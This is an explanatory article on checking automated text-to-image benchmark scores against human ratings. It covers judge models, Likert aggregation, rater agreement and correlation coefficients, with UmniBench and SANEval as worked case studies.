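# Validating automated image-benchmark scores against human ratings

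## How an automated image score is compared with human ratings

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. An image benchmark is a fixed list of prompts and a rule for scoring the resulting pictures, which researchers use to compare generators. In many benchmarks, a program gives each picture a number, the automated score, and a generator's score is the average over all its pictures. Programs misjudge pictures, so benchmark developers usually check the automated scores against human ratings. They ask people to rate some of the same pictures, compute the correlation between the two sets of numbers, and cite a high correlation as grounds for trusting the program on pictures that nobody has rated.

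Software does the scoring mainly because human rating is slow and expensive. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, noted that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, already hosted more than 4,000 models and repositories for text-to-image generation, too many for raters to compare by hand. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, add that human evaluation is hard to reproduce. Their three annotators rated the output of ten image and video generators on 527 prompts, producing 15,810 ratings, and an eleventh generator would require another 1,581. By contrast, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, scored roughly 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring 527 images takes about eight seconds.

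### Three kinds of judge model

The model that produces the automated score is called the judge model. Three common kinds are object detectors, models that measure image-text similarity, and models that answer questions about a picture.

Ghosh and colleagues built their benchmark, GenEval, on an object detector, a vision model that draws a box around every object it recognises and names it. The benchmark's 553 prompts come from templates, such as a photo of a given number of one object, or of one object to the left of another, and each template determines what the program has to check. To check a number, the program counts the boxes. To check a position, it compares the centres of two boxes, and to check a colour, it cuts out the object and passes it to a second model that picks the most likely colour name. A picture scores 1 if every element is right and 0 otherwise. The program also reports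 why a picture failed, for instance that it shows two benches where the prompt asked for three, which makes the score easy to interpret. The detector does badly on overlapping objects of the same kind and on clip art. Detectors also cover only a narrow range of what people ask for. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *TIFA* that an earlier detector-based benchmark missed activities, weather, materials and much else.

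CLIPScore, the standard measure of image-text similarity, works on any prompt. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web to turn a picture or a text into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers. Training brought the vectors of a picture and its true caption closer in direction and moved those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. Hessel and colleagues added this factor because the cosines they observed ranged only from about 0 to about 0.4. They designed the score to judge captions of existing pictures, and builders of image benchmarks adopted it to judge generated pictures against their prompts. The score is a single number with no explanation of why a picture scored high or low. It is also weak on word order and grammar. Lin and colleagues warn that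 CLIP can confuse a prompt about a horse eating grass with one about grass eating a horse.

The question-answering approach splits the prompt into small checks. In TIFA, the method of Hu and colleagues, a language model reads the prompt and writes questions with their correct answers. From "A photo of three dogs" it produces several questions, including a yes/no question on whether there are three dogs and a multiple-choice question on how many there are. A second language model answers the same questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards any question on which the two models disagree. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions by looking at the generated picture, and the score is the share it gets right. VQAScore, from Lin and colleagues, instead asks the model a single question, whether the figure shows the text of the prompt. The score is the probability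 that the model assigns to the answer "Yes". Lin and colleagues object that the longer method produces nonsensical questions when a prompt describes several people doing different things.

Question-answering models used as judges make a fair number of mistakes. Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of their questions about 126 pictures, and the best of the five models they tried matched the human answer 84.5 percent of the time. Only a comparison with human ratings can show whether such errors cancel out over a whole prompt or are concentrated in certain pictures.

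### From ratings to a coefficient

Human ratings are collected as Likert ratings. A Likert rating is one person's answer on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) asked raters, "How well does the image match the description?" Some studies add detailed instructions. Hu and colleagues, for example, told their raters to count the elements of the prompt that were missing or wrong, to weigh objects more heavily than attributes or activities, and to focus on faithfulness rather than image quality. The raters are the panel, and the average rating a picture receives is its panel mean. If three people give a picture 3, 4 and 5, its panel mean is 4.

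A scatter plot shows each rated picture as a dot, with its automated score on the horizontal axis and the panel's mean rating on the vertical axis. The dots form a narrow band that rises from left to right if the judge model's scores largely agree with the panel's, and a shapeless cloud if the two are unrelated. A correlation coefficient summarizes the plot as one number between -1 and 1. Benchmark authors mostly use Pearson r (also written PLCC), which measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, and Spearman ρ (also written SRCC), which measures how consistently one quantity rises with the other.

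Hu and colleagues compared TIFA scores with human ratings of 800 images, which five generators produced from 160 prompts. Each image received two ratings. The two raters' agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. TIFA had a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.60 with the averaged ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore on the same images.

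Some authors report plain agreement instead of a correlation. GenEval marks each image right or wrong, so Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations, five for each of 1,200 images, and counted how often the verdicts matched. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83 percent of the time, and CLIPScore, with a pass mark tuned separately for each type of prompt, agreed with them 80 percent of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time, a figure readers need in order to judge whether 83 percent is a good result.

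Lee and colleagues tested 26 image generators with both human and automated measures and found that the two were generally weakly correlated, particularly for photorealism and aesthetics. Benchmark developers still cite agreement with human ratings to support their automated scores. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark of 2,169 tasks for models that both interpret and generate images, includes a judge model trained for the purpose, which its developers say aligns well with human judgments.

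### UmniBench from start to finish

Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei published UmniBench, a compact example of the whole procedure, in December 2025. It tests unified multimodal models, which are single systems that can generate images, edit them and answer questions about them. The project page, *Unified Understand and Generation Model Oriented Omni-dimensional Benchmark*, lists 533 test cases in 13 domains, including plants, cooking and spatial relations.

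A case has three stages. In the generation stage, the model makes a picture from a prompt. In the interaction stage, it edits that picture to show the result of an event or action. In the counterfactual stage, it replaces one of the things involved and shows how the outcome changes. Each edit starts from the picture the model produced in the previous stage, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end.

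At each stage, the model under test answers questions about the picture it generated. The automated score of a case is the share of its questions, across all three stages, that the model answers correctly. Bagel-think, the best unified model on the UmniBench leaderboard, scores 87.39 percent in the generation stage, 80.03 in the interaction stage and 66.58 in the counterfactual stage, for an overall score of 77.85. Lumina-DiMOO ranks last among the eight unified models, with an overall score of 51.90.

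Twenty-four volunteers of varied educational and cultural backgrounds rated images from 1 to 5, with a higher number for a closer match between image and prompt. The human score for each case was the average of what the paper calls "the three ratings". Across cases, the PLCC between the human and automated scores was 0.828 and the SRCC was 0.808. The paper concludes that people and the benchmark agree strongly, and that the automated score can serve as a reliable proxy for human assessment in large-scale evaluation.

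The Spearman coefficient of 0.808 is well above the 0.60 that Hu and colleagues obtained for TIFA, but the two studies used different pictures, prompts and raters. A difference in any of these could change the coefficient even if the judge were no better or worse.

### What the authors do not report

The main text leaves out some facts about the user study that readers need to judge how far they can rely on the two coefficients.

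- **The number of cases.** The benchmark has 533, but the authors do not say whether the volunteers rated all of them or a sample, nor how the authors drew the sample if there was one.
- **The models whose images the volunteers saw.** The leaderboard has eight unified models, whose overall scores lie as much as 26 points apart. There are also separate runs for single abilities, in which other systems fill in for the rest. When the authors test a model's understanding alone, for example, GPT-4o and FLUX.1-Fill supply the pictures. The dots could come from one of these systems or from a mixture.
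- **The number of people who rated each image.** Twenty-four is the number recruited, which by itself reveals nothing about how many of them looked at any one picture.
- **How far the raters agreed.** There is no counterpart to the alpha of 0.67 for TIFA or the 88 percent for GenEval.
- **An interval for either coefficient.** The plot has a shaded 95 percent confidence band, but the band belongs to the regression line through the dots. It marks the uncertainty about where the line runs, and a reader cannot take it as a range for 0.828 or 0.808.

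The phrase "the three ratings" looks at first as if it supplied the number of raters. It has two natural readings. Three people may have rated each case, in which case the human score is an average over people. But a case also has three stages, each with a picture of its own, and the three ratings may be one for each picture. The human score would then be an average over pictures, possibly with a single person's opinion behind every one of them. (It is also possible that each of the three was already an average over several volunteers.)

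The volunteers' workload would be reasonable under either reading, so it doesn't show which is correct. One model's run through all 533 cases produces 1,599 pictures, so each of the 24 volunteers would have judged about 67 pictures if each picture got one rating, or about 200 if each got three. The description of the study also doesn't make clear what information volunteers had in the later stages, where the prompt is an instruction for changing an earlier picture. Someone who sees only the edited picture and the instruction cannot easily tell what the model changed.

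The UmniBench project page covers the cases, the scoring formula, the leaderboard and the main findings, but contains nothing about the volunteers or their ratings.

Lin and colleagues report 15,810 ratings, which is the product of 527 prompts, ten generators and three raters. A reader can't calculate the size of UmniBench's rating study in this way.

- How much of a case's human score reflects the pictures, and how much reflects the particular people who happened to rate them?
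- How high a correlation could even a flawless judge model have reached with ratings of that quality?
- How far might 0.828 and 0.808 have moved if the authors had drawn other cases?
- Would the coefficients be as high among pictures from one good model as among pictures from good and bad models together?
- And would they hold for a generator that was not in the study at all?

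## From individual Likert ratings to one human score per image

An image's mean panel rating, such as 3.67, depends not only on the image but also on what the researchers asked, whom they asked and how they combined the answers. Changing any of these three choices can change how well the ratings correlate with the automated scores.

### The question, the labels and the raters

HEIM, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, and GenAI-Bench, the prompt collection of Lin and colleagues, both have well-documented rating protocols. Both ask raters how well the image matches the description, on a five-point scale with every point labeled. A 1 means no match at all, a 2 significant discrepancies, a 3 several minor discrepancies, a 4 only a few minor ones, and a 5 an exact match.

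The wording comes from *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023), which tested it against a vaguer version with typical Likert labels. The test used 200 captioned images, half real photographs and half generated. With the vague labels, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 means chance, was 0.07 for the match with the caption and 0.18 for image quality. Changing only the wording raised these values to 0.26 and 0.39, which is still low agreement but no longer near chance.

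The choice of raters also affected both agreement and the scores themselves. Otani and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tried several entry requirements on the same job. Workers who only had to be adults with a long record of approved tasks took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their alphas were about 0.1. Workers with the site's "Masters" status took 25 seconds, and their alphas were 0.53 for quality and 0.44 for the match. The first group gave the generated pictures an average quality of 3.81 on a five-point scale, against 2.65 from the Masters.

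HEIM adopted the Masters requirement and collected at least five ratings per image, while GenAI-Bench collected three. More ratings make an average steadier, and a later section calculates by how much. HEIM paid two cents per question, based on a wage of $16 an hour, which allows four and a half seconds for each answer. In the main study of Otani and colleagues, the median time for a task with two questions was 18 seconds.

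Training can be as simple as a few worked examples. Otani and colleagues showed their raters an image that matched its caption except that the cat was not sitting on the keyboard, and told them to choose "Has a few minor discrepancies". Someone else might call a misplaced cat a significant discrepancy. The example gives raters a common standard, but the researchers chose it, and a judge model that penalises spatial errors heavily may then correlate less well with the ratings.

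### What an average assumes and what it hides

A Likert scale is ordinal, meaning its points have an order but no fixed distances between them. A rater who chooses "a few minor discrepancies" over "several minor discrepancies" thinks the image is better, but we can't tell from the answer how much better. The researcher assigns the numbers 1 to 5, and averaging them assumes that every step is the same size, so the step from "significant" to "several minor" discrepancies counts as much as the step from "several minor" to "a few minor".

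The numbers assigned to the labels can decide which of two pictures scores higher. Suppose three people give picture A the ratings 2, 4 and 4, and picture B the ratings 3, 3 and 3. A has the higher mean, 3.33 against 3. Now suppose that raters see a wide gap between significant and minor discrepancies, so that the five labels are really worth 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. A's mean becomes 3.67 and B's becomes 4. Both sets of numbers preserve the order of the labels, and nothing in the ratings shows which is right. But if A's lowest rating is at least as high as B's lowest, and the same holds for the middle and highest ratings, B cannot come out ahead under any numbers that keep the labels in order.

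The assumption of equal steps is especially doubtful for some scales. HEIM's photorealism question runs from "AI-generated photo" through "Neutral" to "Real photo", and its fourth answer is "Probably a real photo, but with irregular textures and shapes". A rater has to combine a guess about the image's origin with a judgment of its flaws, so it isn't obvious what a one-point increase means.

A mean also hides disagreement. The ratings 3, 3, 3 and the ratings 1, 3, 5 both average 3. In the first case, every rater sees several minor discrepancies. In the second, one sees no match and another sees a perfect one, perhaps because the prompt is ambiguous or someone clicked carelessly. A judge model that gives both images a middling score appears equally accurate on both, although only one of the three raters gave the second image a 3. Reporting the standard deviation with the mean would distinguish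 the two cases, since it is 0 for the first and 2 for the second.

Otani and colleagues used a much larger panel, collecting 60 ratings for each of 26 pictures. Some of the histograms had several peaks, meaning that raters had gathered around different answers. Otani and colleagues suggest that evaluators may need something other than an average. They had picked these pictures because earlier raters disagreed about them, so the histograms show that opinion can split but not how often it does.

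### Other ways to combine the ratings

The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted. With an odd number of raters, it requires no assumption about the distances between labels. In the example above, picture A has the higher median whatever values the labels take. But three raters can produce only five different medians, so many pictures end up tied. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole point gives scores that are just as coarse and still assumes equal steps between labels.

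| Four ratings | Mean | Median | Rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 or 5 |

The result in the last row depends on how the software rounds halves. Some programs round them up, while others, including Python, round them to the nearest even number, so 4.5 becomes 4. Each of the three summaries has the same value in the first and second rows of the table.

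Researchers can also standardise each person's ratings before averaging, which corrects for strict and lenient raters. They subtract the rater's average from each rating and divide the result by the rater's standard deviation. Suppose a lenient rater averages 4 and a strict one averages 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A 4 from the lenient rater becomes 0 and a 3 from the strict rater becomes 1, so the image with the lower raw rating gets the higher score.

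How much standardising each rater's scores helps depends on which raters saw which pictures. If every rater saw every picture, subtracting each rater's average lowers every picture's mean score by the same amount and leaves any correlation unchanged. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation can still change the correlation, because it gives more weight to raters who use a narrow part of the scale. If different people rated different pictures, a rater's low average may reflect bad pictures rather than harsh scoring, so standardising can remove real differences in quality. Otani and colleagues, whose 148 raters each did about 100 tasks on average, therefore adjusted each rating by the average for the same picture. This left fewer raters with extreme averages, though a few outliers remained.

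### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if ratings had nothing to do with the pictures:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same picture, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. If raters always agree, D_o is 0 and alpha is 1. If two ratings of the same picture differ on average as much as two random ratings from the collection, alpha is 0. A negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance.

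The researcher also has to choose how to measure disagreement between ratings. The nominal version treats any two different ratings as equally far apart. The interval version squares the difference between them, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. The ordinal version measures the distance between two points on the scale by how many of the collected ratings lie between them.

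If two raters give three pictures the pairs of ratings 1 and 2, 3 and 3, and 5 and 4, the squared differences within pairs are 1, 0 and 1, so their average, D_o, is 0.67. The average squared difference across all possible pairings of the six ratings is 4, so the interval alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. The nominal alpha for the same ratings is only 0.29, because two of the three pairs don't match exactly. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

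Alpha also depends on how much the pictures vary in quality. If they are all similar, D_e is small, and ordinary differences of opinion lower alpha more. Otani and colleagues found alphas of 0.41 for quality and 0.48 for the caption match on everyday captions, but 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. They suggest that failed pictures and complex texts are harder to judge. The everyday set also included real photographs, which raters scored far above the generated pictures, and this wider spread would raise alpha even if the raters were no more careful.

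Alpha measures how well single ratings agree, so it is a poor guide to how many raters a study needs. Adding raters makes the average score more reliable but does not systematically raise alpha. In *ImagenHub* (2023), a project to standardise image evaluation, ten people rated 15 generated images. Alpha was about 0.70 with three raters and 0.64 with ten, while the average score hardly changed, and the project settled on three raters for efficiency. A high alpha also doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because raters who all misread the question in the same way will still agree with each other.

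For GenAI-Bench, Lin and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 for images and 0.70 for videos. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a paper on the same collection, describes this as substantial agreement.

### What papers report about their raters

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers published from 2017 to 2022 and found human evaluation in only 20. Of those, 18 gave the number of samples and 11 gave the number of raters, but only 4 gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how far the raters agreed. Only 3 used a numerical scale, while most asked people to choose between images or rank them.

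Papers from 2025 and 2026 are uneven in how they report rater agreement. As the previous section described, UmniBench gives neither the agreement nor the number of people behind each human score. *VQ-VA World* (2025), which tests models that answer questions with pictures, reports that its raters agreed 82.5 percent of the time on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. This percentage is not corrected for chance agreement. If two raters scored pictures at random, each giving a 2 nine times in ten and a 1 otherwise, they would still agree 82 percent of the time. The paper also reports 80.6 percent agreement between GPT-4o, acting as judge, and the human ratings, a figure with the same limitation.

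*What Makes a Good Generated Image* (2025) reports alpha, but only one person judged each pair of images, so it could not compare different people's judgments of the same pair. It groups the judgments by generator instead. A positive alpha then means that judgments of the same generator resemble each other more than judgments in general do, which could happen even if two people would disagree about most individual pairs.

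Two papers from neighbouring fields report reliability more fully. *AUV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the look of user interfaces, reports ordinal alphas from 0.328 to 0.431 for its eight criteria. For the fit between image and text, alpha is 0.402, while the reliability of the average of three ratings is 0.667. For *Vision2Code* (2026), a test of models that turn pictures into program code, four people rated the same 180 examples. The reliability was 0.753 for one person's ratings and 0.924 for the four-person mean, each with a 95 percent interval. These few papers show that readers of a 2026 benchmark can reasonably ask for good reporting, though they can't show how common it has become.

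### SANEval and the effect of rounding

Readers also need to know how the researchers combined each image's ratings into one score. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this step. The benchmark combines an object detector that accepts any object name with models that read the prompt and check attributes such as colour. Four experts each rated the same 500 prompt-image pairs from 1 (Poor) to 5 (Perfect), with 100 pairs each for spatial relations, number, colour, shape and texture.

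Pramanik and colleagues averaged the four ratings of each picture and rounded the result to a whole number. These rounded averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.222 with the automated score. The unrounded averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.104 and a Spearman correlation of 0.075. The Spearman correlation had a p-value of 0.091, meaning that if the two rankings were unrelated, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur about 9 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent threshold, the study does not establish that the rankings are related.

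The automated score followed the human ratings weakly, and disagreement among the raters does not explain this. Their ordinal alpha was 0.848, which indicates close agreement. Their nominal alpha was lower, at 0.585, so many of their disagreements must have been small.

Strangely, rounding the panel means more than doubled their correlation with the automated score. Rounding moves a mean by at most half a point and discards real distinctions, so one would expect it to lower the correlation slightly. For the correlation to rise this much, the automated score has to be related to which averages were rounded up and which were rounded down. If the rounded and unrounded averages correlate at 0.98, which is plausible for ratings that use most of the scale, the score would have to correlate at about 0.6 with the small component that rounding introduced, even though it correlates at only 0.104 with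 the averages themselves. Nothing in the benchmark's design suggests a reason for this relationship, and Pramanik and colleagues offer no explanation. Their public release omits the individual ratings, so outsiders can't look for one.

SANEval has the highest correlation with human ratings with or without rounding, but the size of its lead depends on the rounding. On the same images, GenEval's correlation is -0.030 with rounding and -0.027 without, and that of CompBench++, another detector-based benchmark, is -0.016 and -0.005. Pramanik and colleagues report both SANEval figures in their abstract. If they had reported only 0.222 as the correlation with human ratings, readers could not have known that an equally ordinary way of averaging gives half as much. A paper should therefore state its aggregation rule, ideally one fixed before anyone computes a correlation, and release the individual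 ratings so that others can try a different rule.

### Changing the rating format

Researchers can also replace the Likert scale. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, used four formats to collect more than 100,000 annotations of pictures from four generators. In the Likert format, people rated how well the picture matched the prompt from 1 to 5. In the word-level format, they marked which words of the prompt the picture got right. In the question-based format, they answered a list of questions, such as whether there is a cat and whether it is a cartoon. In the side-by-side format, they saw two generators' pictures for one prompt and chose the better match.

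Half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing collections, and the other half tested particular skills such as counting or rendering text. The table gives the range of alphas across the four generators, except for side-by-side choices, where it gives the average. It also gives the Spearman correlation with the researchers' own automated metric, Gecko, which has a model answer questions about the picture.

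| Format | Alpha, existing prompts | Alpha, skill prompts | Gecko metric ρ, existing prompts | Gecko metric ρ, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Word-level | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Question-based | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Side-by-side | 0.45 | 0.49 | – | – |

On the existing prompts, the metric's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.43 when the human score came from marked words instead of Likert ratings, with the same images and automated scores. The correlation for VQAScore, its closest competitor, fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The two metrics differed by at most 0.04 in any one format on these prompts, so changing the format affected the correlation several times more than changing the metric. All eight automated scores correlated best with the Likert ratings on these prompts, even though raters generally agreed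 more closely when they marked words.

The format also affected which generator ranked higher. On the existing prompts, Likert and word-level ratings put Stable Diffusion 1.5 significantly ahead of Google's Imagen, while the question-based and side-by-side formats put Imagen ahead. The four formats did not all produce the same result for any of the six pairs of generators on these prompts, but they did for five of the six on the skill prompts. Human scores thus seem to depend less on the format when the prompt describes something easy to check.

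Wiles and colleagues traced part of the conflict between formats to prompts that are hard to judge in any format. One prompt is for a bottle of Irn-Bru, which a rater may never have seen, and another is for "a futuristic sculpture", which is a matter of taste. They therefore selected 1,256 prompts on which raters disagreed relatively little in the Likert, word-level and question-based formats, and the formats conflicted less often on these prompts. They acknowledge that the resulting test has fewer and perhaps easier prompts. A judge model that does well on it may still do poorly on images that people disagree about.

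## What Pearson, Spearman and Kendall each measure

Once every picture has an automated score and a panel mean, researchers must choose a coefficient to summarize how closely the two are related. Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ can differ widely on the same pictures because each responds to different features of the data. Two small invented examples show this. In both, the automated score is the number of questions out of nine that a picture passes, and three people rate each picture from 1 to 5.

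### Pearson r

To compute Pearson r, subtract the average automated score from each picture's score, and the average panel mean from each picture's panel mean. Then multiply the two differences for each picture. The product is positive if the picture is above average on both measures or below average on both, and negative otherwise. Pearson r is the sum of these products, divided by a quantity that keeps the result between -1 and 1:

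r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a picture's automated score, y is its panel mean, a bar marks an average, and Σ means the sum over all pictures. In the first example, the average score is 5.83 and the average panel mean is 2.94.

| Picture | Score | Panel mean | Score minus average | Panel mean minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.33 | -3.83 | -1.61 | 6.18 |
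| B | 4 | 1.67 | -1.83 | -1.28 | 2.34 |
| C | 5 | 2.00 | -0.83 | -0.94 | 0.79 |
| D | 7 | 3.00 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| E | 8 | 4.67 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 3.73 |
| F | 9 | 5.00 | 3.17 | 2.06 | 6.51 |

The products add up to 19.61. The squared differences add up to 34.83 for the scores and 12.31 for the panel means, so r is 19.61 / √(34.83 × 12.31), or 0.95. Pearson r reaches 1 only if all the dots lie on one rising straight line, and these dots follow a curve. From A to B the score rises by two points and the panel mean by a third of a point, while from D to E the score rises by one point and the panel mean by 1.67.

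Adding a constant to every automated score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, does not change Pearson's r. An added constant shifts the average by the same amount, so each score's difference from the average stays the same. A multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels. Counts out of nine and percentages therefore give the same r, and the factor of 2.5 in CLIPScore does not affect its correlation with human ratings. Spearman and Kendall don't change either, since they use only the order of the scores. A judge model that scores every picture 20 percentage points too high gets the same three coefficients as it would without that error, so detecting the error requires a measure of absolute agreement.

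Two measures can be related even when their correlation coefficient is 0. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that independent variables have a Pearson r of 0, but an r of 0 doesn't imply independence. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with panel means of 4, 2, 1, 2 and 4 give 0 on all three coefficients, even though the panel mean can be predicted exactly from the score.

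### Spearman ρ

Spearman ρ is Pearson r computed on ranks. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, with the panel means ranked the same way. In the first example both columns become 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so ρ is exactly 1. The bend that kept r at 0.95 disappears because ranks show that E scores higher than D but not by how much.

When no two pictures share a value, a shortcut gives the same answer:

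ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a picture's two ranks, and n is the number of pictures. The second example has five pictures, one of which is very poor.

| Picture | Score | Panel mean | Product for Pearson | Rank of score | Rank of panel mean | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1.00 | 13.17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 6 | 4.67 | -0.23 | 2 | 5 | -3 |
| I | 7 | 4.00 | 0.37 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
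| J | 8 | 4.33 | 1.44 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| K | 9 | 3.67 | 0.37 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The products of the paired deviations from average add up to 15.13. The squared deviations add up to 38.8 for the scores and 8.58 for the panel means, so Pearson's r is 15.13 / √(38.8 × 8.58), or 0.83. The squared rank differences add up to 18, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 18)/120, or 0.10.

Picture G alone contributes 13.17 of the 15.13. Without it, both coefficients fall to -0.80, because the judge model puts the four good pictures in nearly the opposite order from the panel. The linear trend that Pearson r measures runs from one terrible picture to a cluster of decent ones. Spearman's ρ limits G's influence because G is only one rank below the next picture however bad it is, but including G still raises ρ from -0.80 to 0.10.

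*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) warns that an outlier can also hide a real relationship, for instance when a metric gives a high score to the item that people rate worst. UmniBench's Pearson coefficient, 0.828, is almost the same as in the example above, but its Spearman coefficient, 0.808, shows that a single stray picture can't explain UmniBench's result.

### Kendall's τ

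Kendall's τ compares pictures two at a time. A pair is concordant if the judge model and the panel prefer the same picture, and discordant if they prefer different ones. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

All 15 pairs in the first example are concordant, so τ is 1. In the second example, five of the ten pairs are concordant (the four that include G, and the pair I and J) and five are discordant, so τ is 0. Without ties, τ converts directly to a proportion of pairs, so a τ of 0.6 means the judge model orders 80 percent of pairs as the panel does and reverses the other 20 percent.

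*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proves that Pearson r stays the same if the raw values are replaced by the differences between all pairs of values, so all three coefficients can be compared by what they use from each pair. Pearson uses the size of the gap between the two values, Spearman uses the gap between their ranks, and Kendall uses only the direction of the gap. Two pictures with panel means of 4.33 and 4.67 therefore count as much towards Kendall's τ as two with panel means of 1 and 5.

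### Ties and average ranks

Benchmark data contain many ties. A score based on nine pass-or-fail questions has only ten possible values, from 0 to 9, so among 200 pictures at least 20 must share the same automated score. The mean of three ratings from 1 to 5 has only thirteen possible values, because the ratings add up to a whole number from 3 to 15.

Ties become much more common when ratings bunch near the top of the scale. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of ties in several collections of rated text. In one, three people rated news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The share of ties was 0.10 for coherence but 0.67 for factual consistency, on which most summaries did very well. Judge models also produce ties. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked once for a score from 1 to 5, the share of ties averaged 0.45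 across the collections. Averaging ten of its answers reduced this to 0.18.

Tied pictures share the average of the ranks they occupy, so scores of 7, 9 and 9 get the ranks 1, 2.5 and 2.5. Pearson r on these average ranks is still a valid Spearman ρ, but the shortcut formula no longer gives the correct value. It assumes that each column contains every rank from 1 to n exactly once, and ties make the ranks less spread out than that.

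The error can be large. Suppose a judge model gives picture P an 8 and the other nine pictures a 9, while the panel gives a different picture, Q, a 4 and the other nine a 5. In each set of scores, the lowest picture has rank 1 and the others share rank 6, the average of places 2 to 10. The rank differences are -5 for P, 5 for Q and 0 for the rest, so the shortcut gives 1 − 300/990, or 0.70. Pearson r on the same ranks is -0.11, which is the sensible result because the judge model and the panel rate different pictures lowest.

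*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal writing, defines Spearman's coefficient through ranks and notes that the shortcut formula is equivalent only when there are no ties. The appendix of Gao and colleagues gives only the shortcut, though their data contain many ties. Standard statistical software computes the coefficient from the ranks, so a paper that prints the shortcut may still report correct values.

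The usual version of Kendall's coefficient for tied data is τ-b:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tx)(C + D + Ty)]

Tx is the number of pairs tied only on the automated score, and Ty is the number tied only on the panel mean. Among the ten pictures above, P and Q form the only discordant pair, and no pair is concordant. P has the same panel mean as each of the other eight pictures, and Q has the same judge-model score as each of them, so Tx and Ty are both 8. τ-b is therefore -1 / √(9 × 9), or -0.11. In the remaining 28 pairs, the judge model and the panel both rate the two pictures equally, but pairs tied on both measures have no effect on τ-b.

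If a judge model gives every picture the same score, all three formulas divide zero by zero and the coefficient is undefined.

### The debate over ties

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) argue that a metric should get credit for recognising that two outputs are equally good. Their evidence comes from machine translation, where experts mark errors and many translations have none. In one English–German test set, 53 percent of the pairs were tied.

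Deutsch and colleagues illustrate a problem with Kendall's τ-b using six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which matches every tie and reverses one pair. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks the four translations that people scored equally. Kendall's τ-b is almost the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers instead propose pairwise accuracy, which is the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly scores as tied. The first metric's pairwise accuracy is 0.93 and the second's is 0.60.

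This kind of accuracy puts metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage because they almost never produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which counts two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold. It tries the possible thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

The treatment of ties greatly affected how real metrics ranked. A metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score gave equal scores to both items in about 70 percent of the English–German pairs. It ranked first of 18 under τ-b, fifteenth under an older version of τ that counts a metric's ties as errors, and sixth under calibrated accuracy.

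Ties can also inflate an average coefficient. Some studies compute a coefficient for each source text and average the results, leaving out texts for which it is undefined. A metric can then get a higher average by giving equal scores wherever the comparison is hard. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by sorting one metric's scores into a few coarse bins, which raised its average τ-b by a wide margin. An image benchmark that averages coefficients over prompts has the same weakness, so it should report how many prompts it left out.

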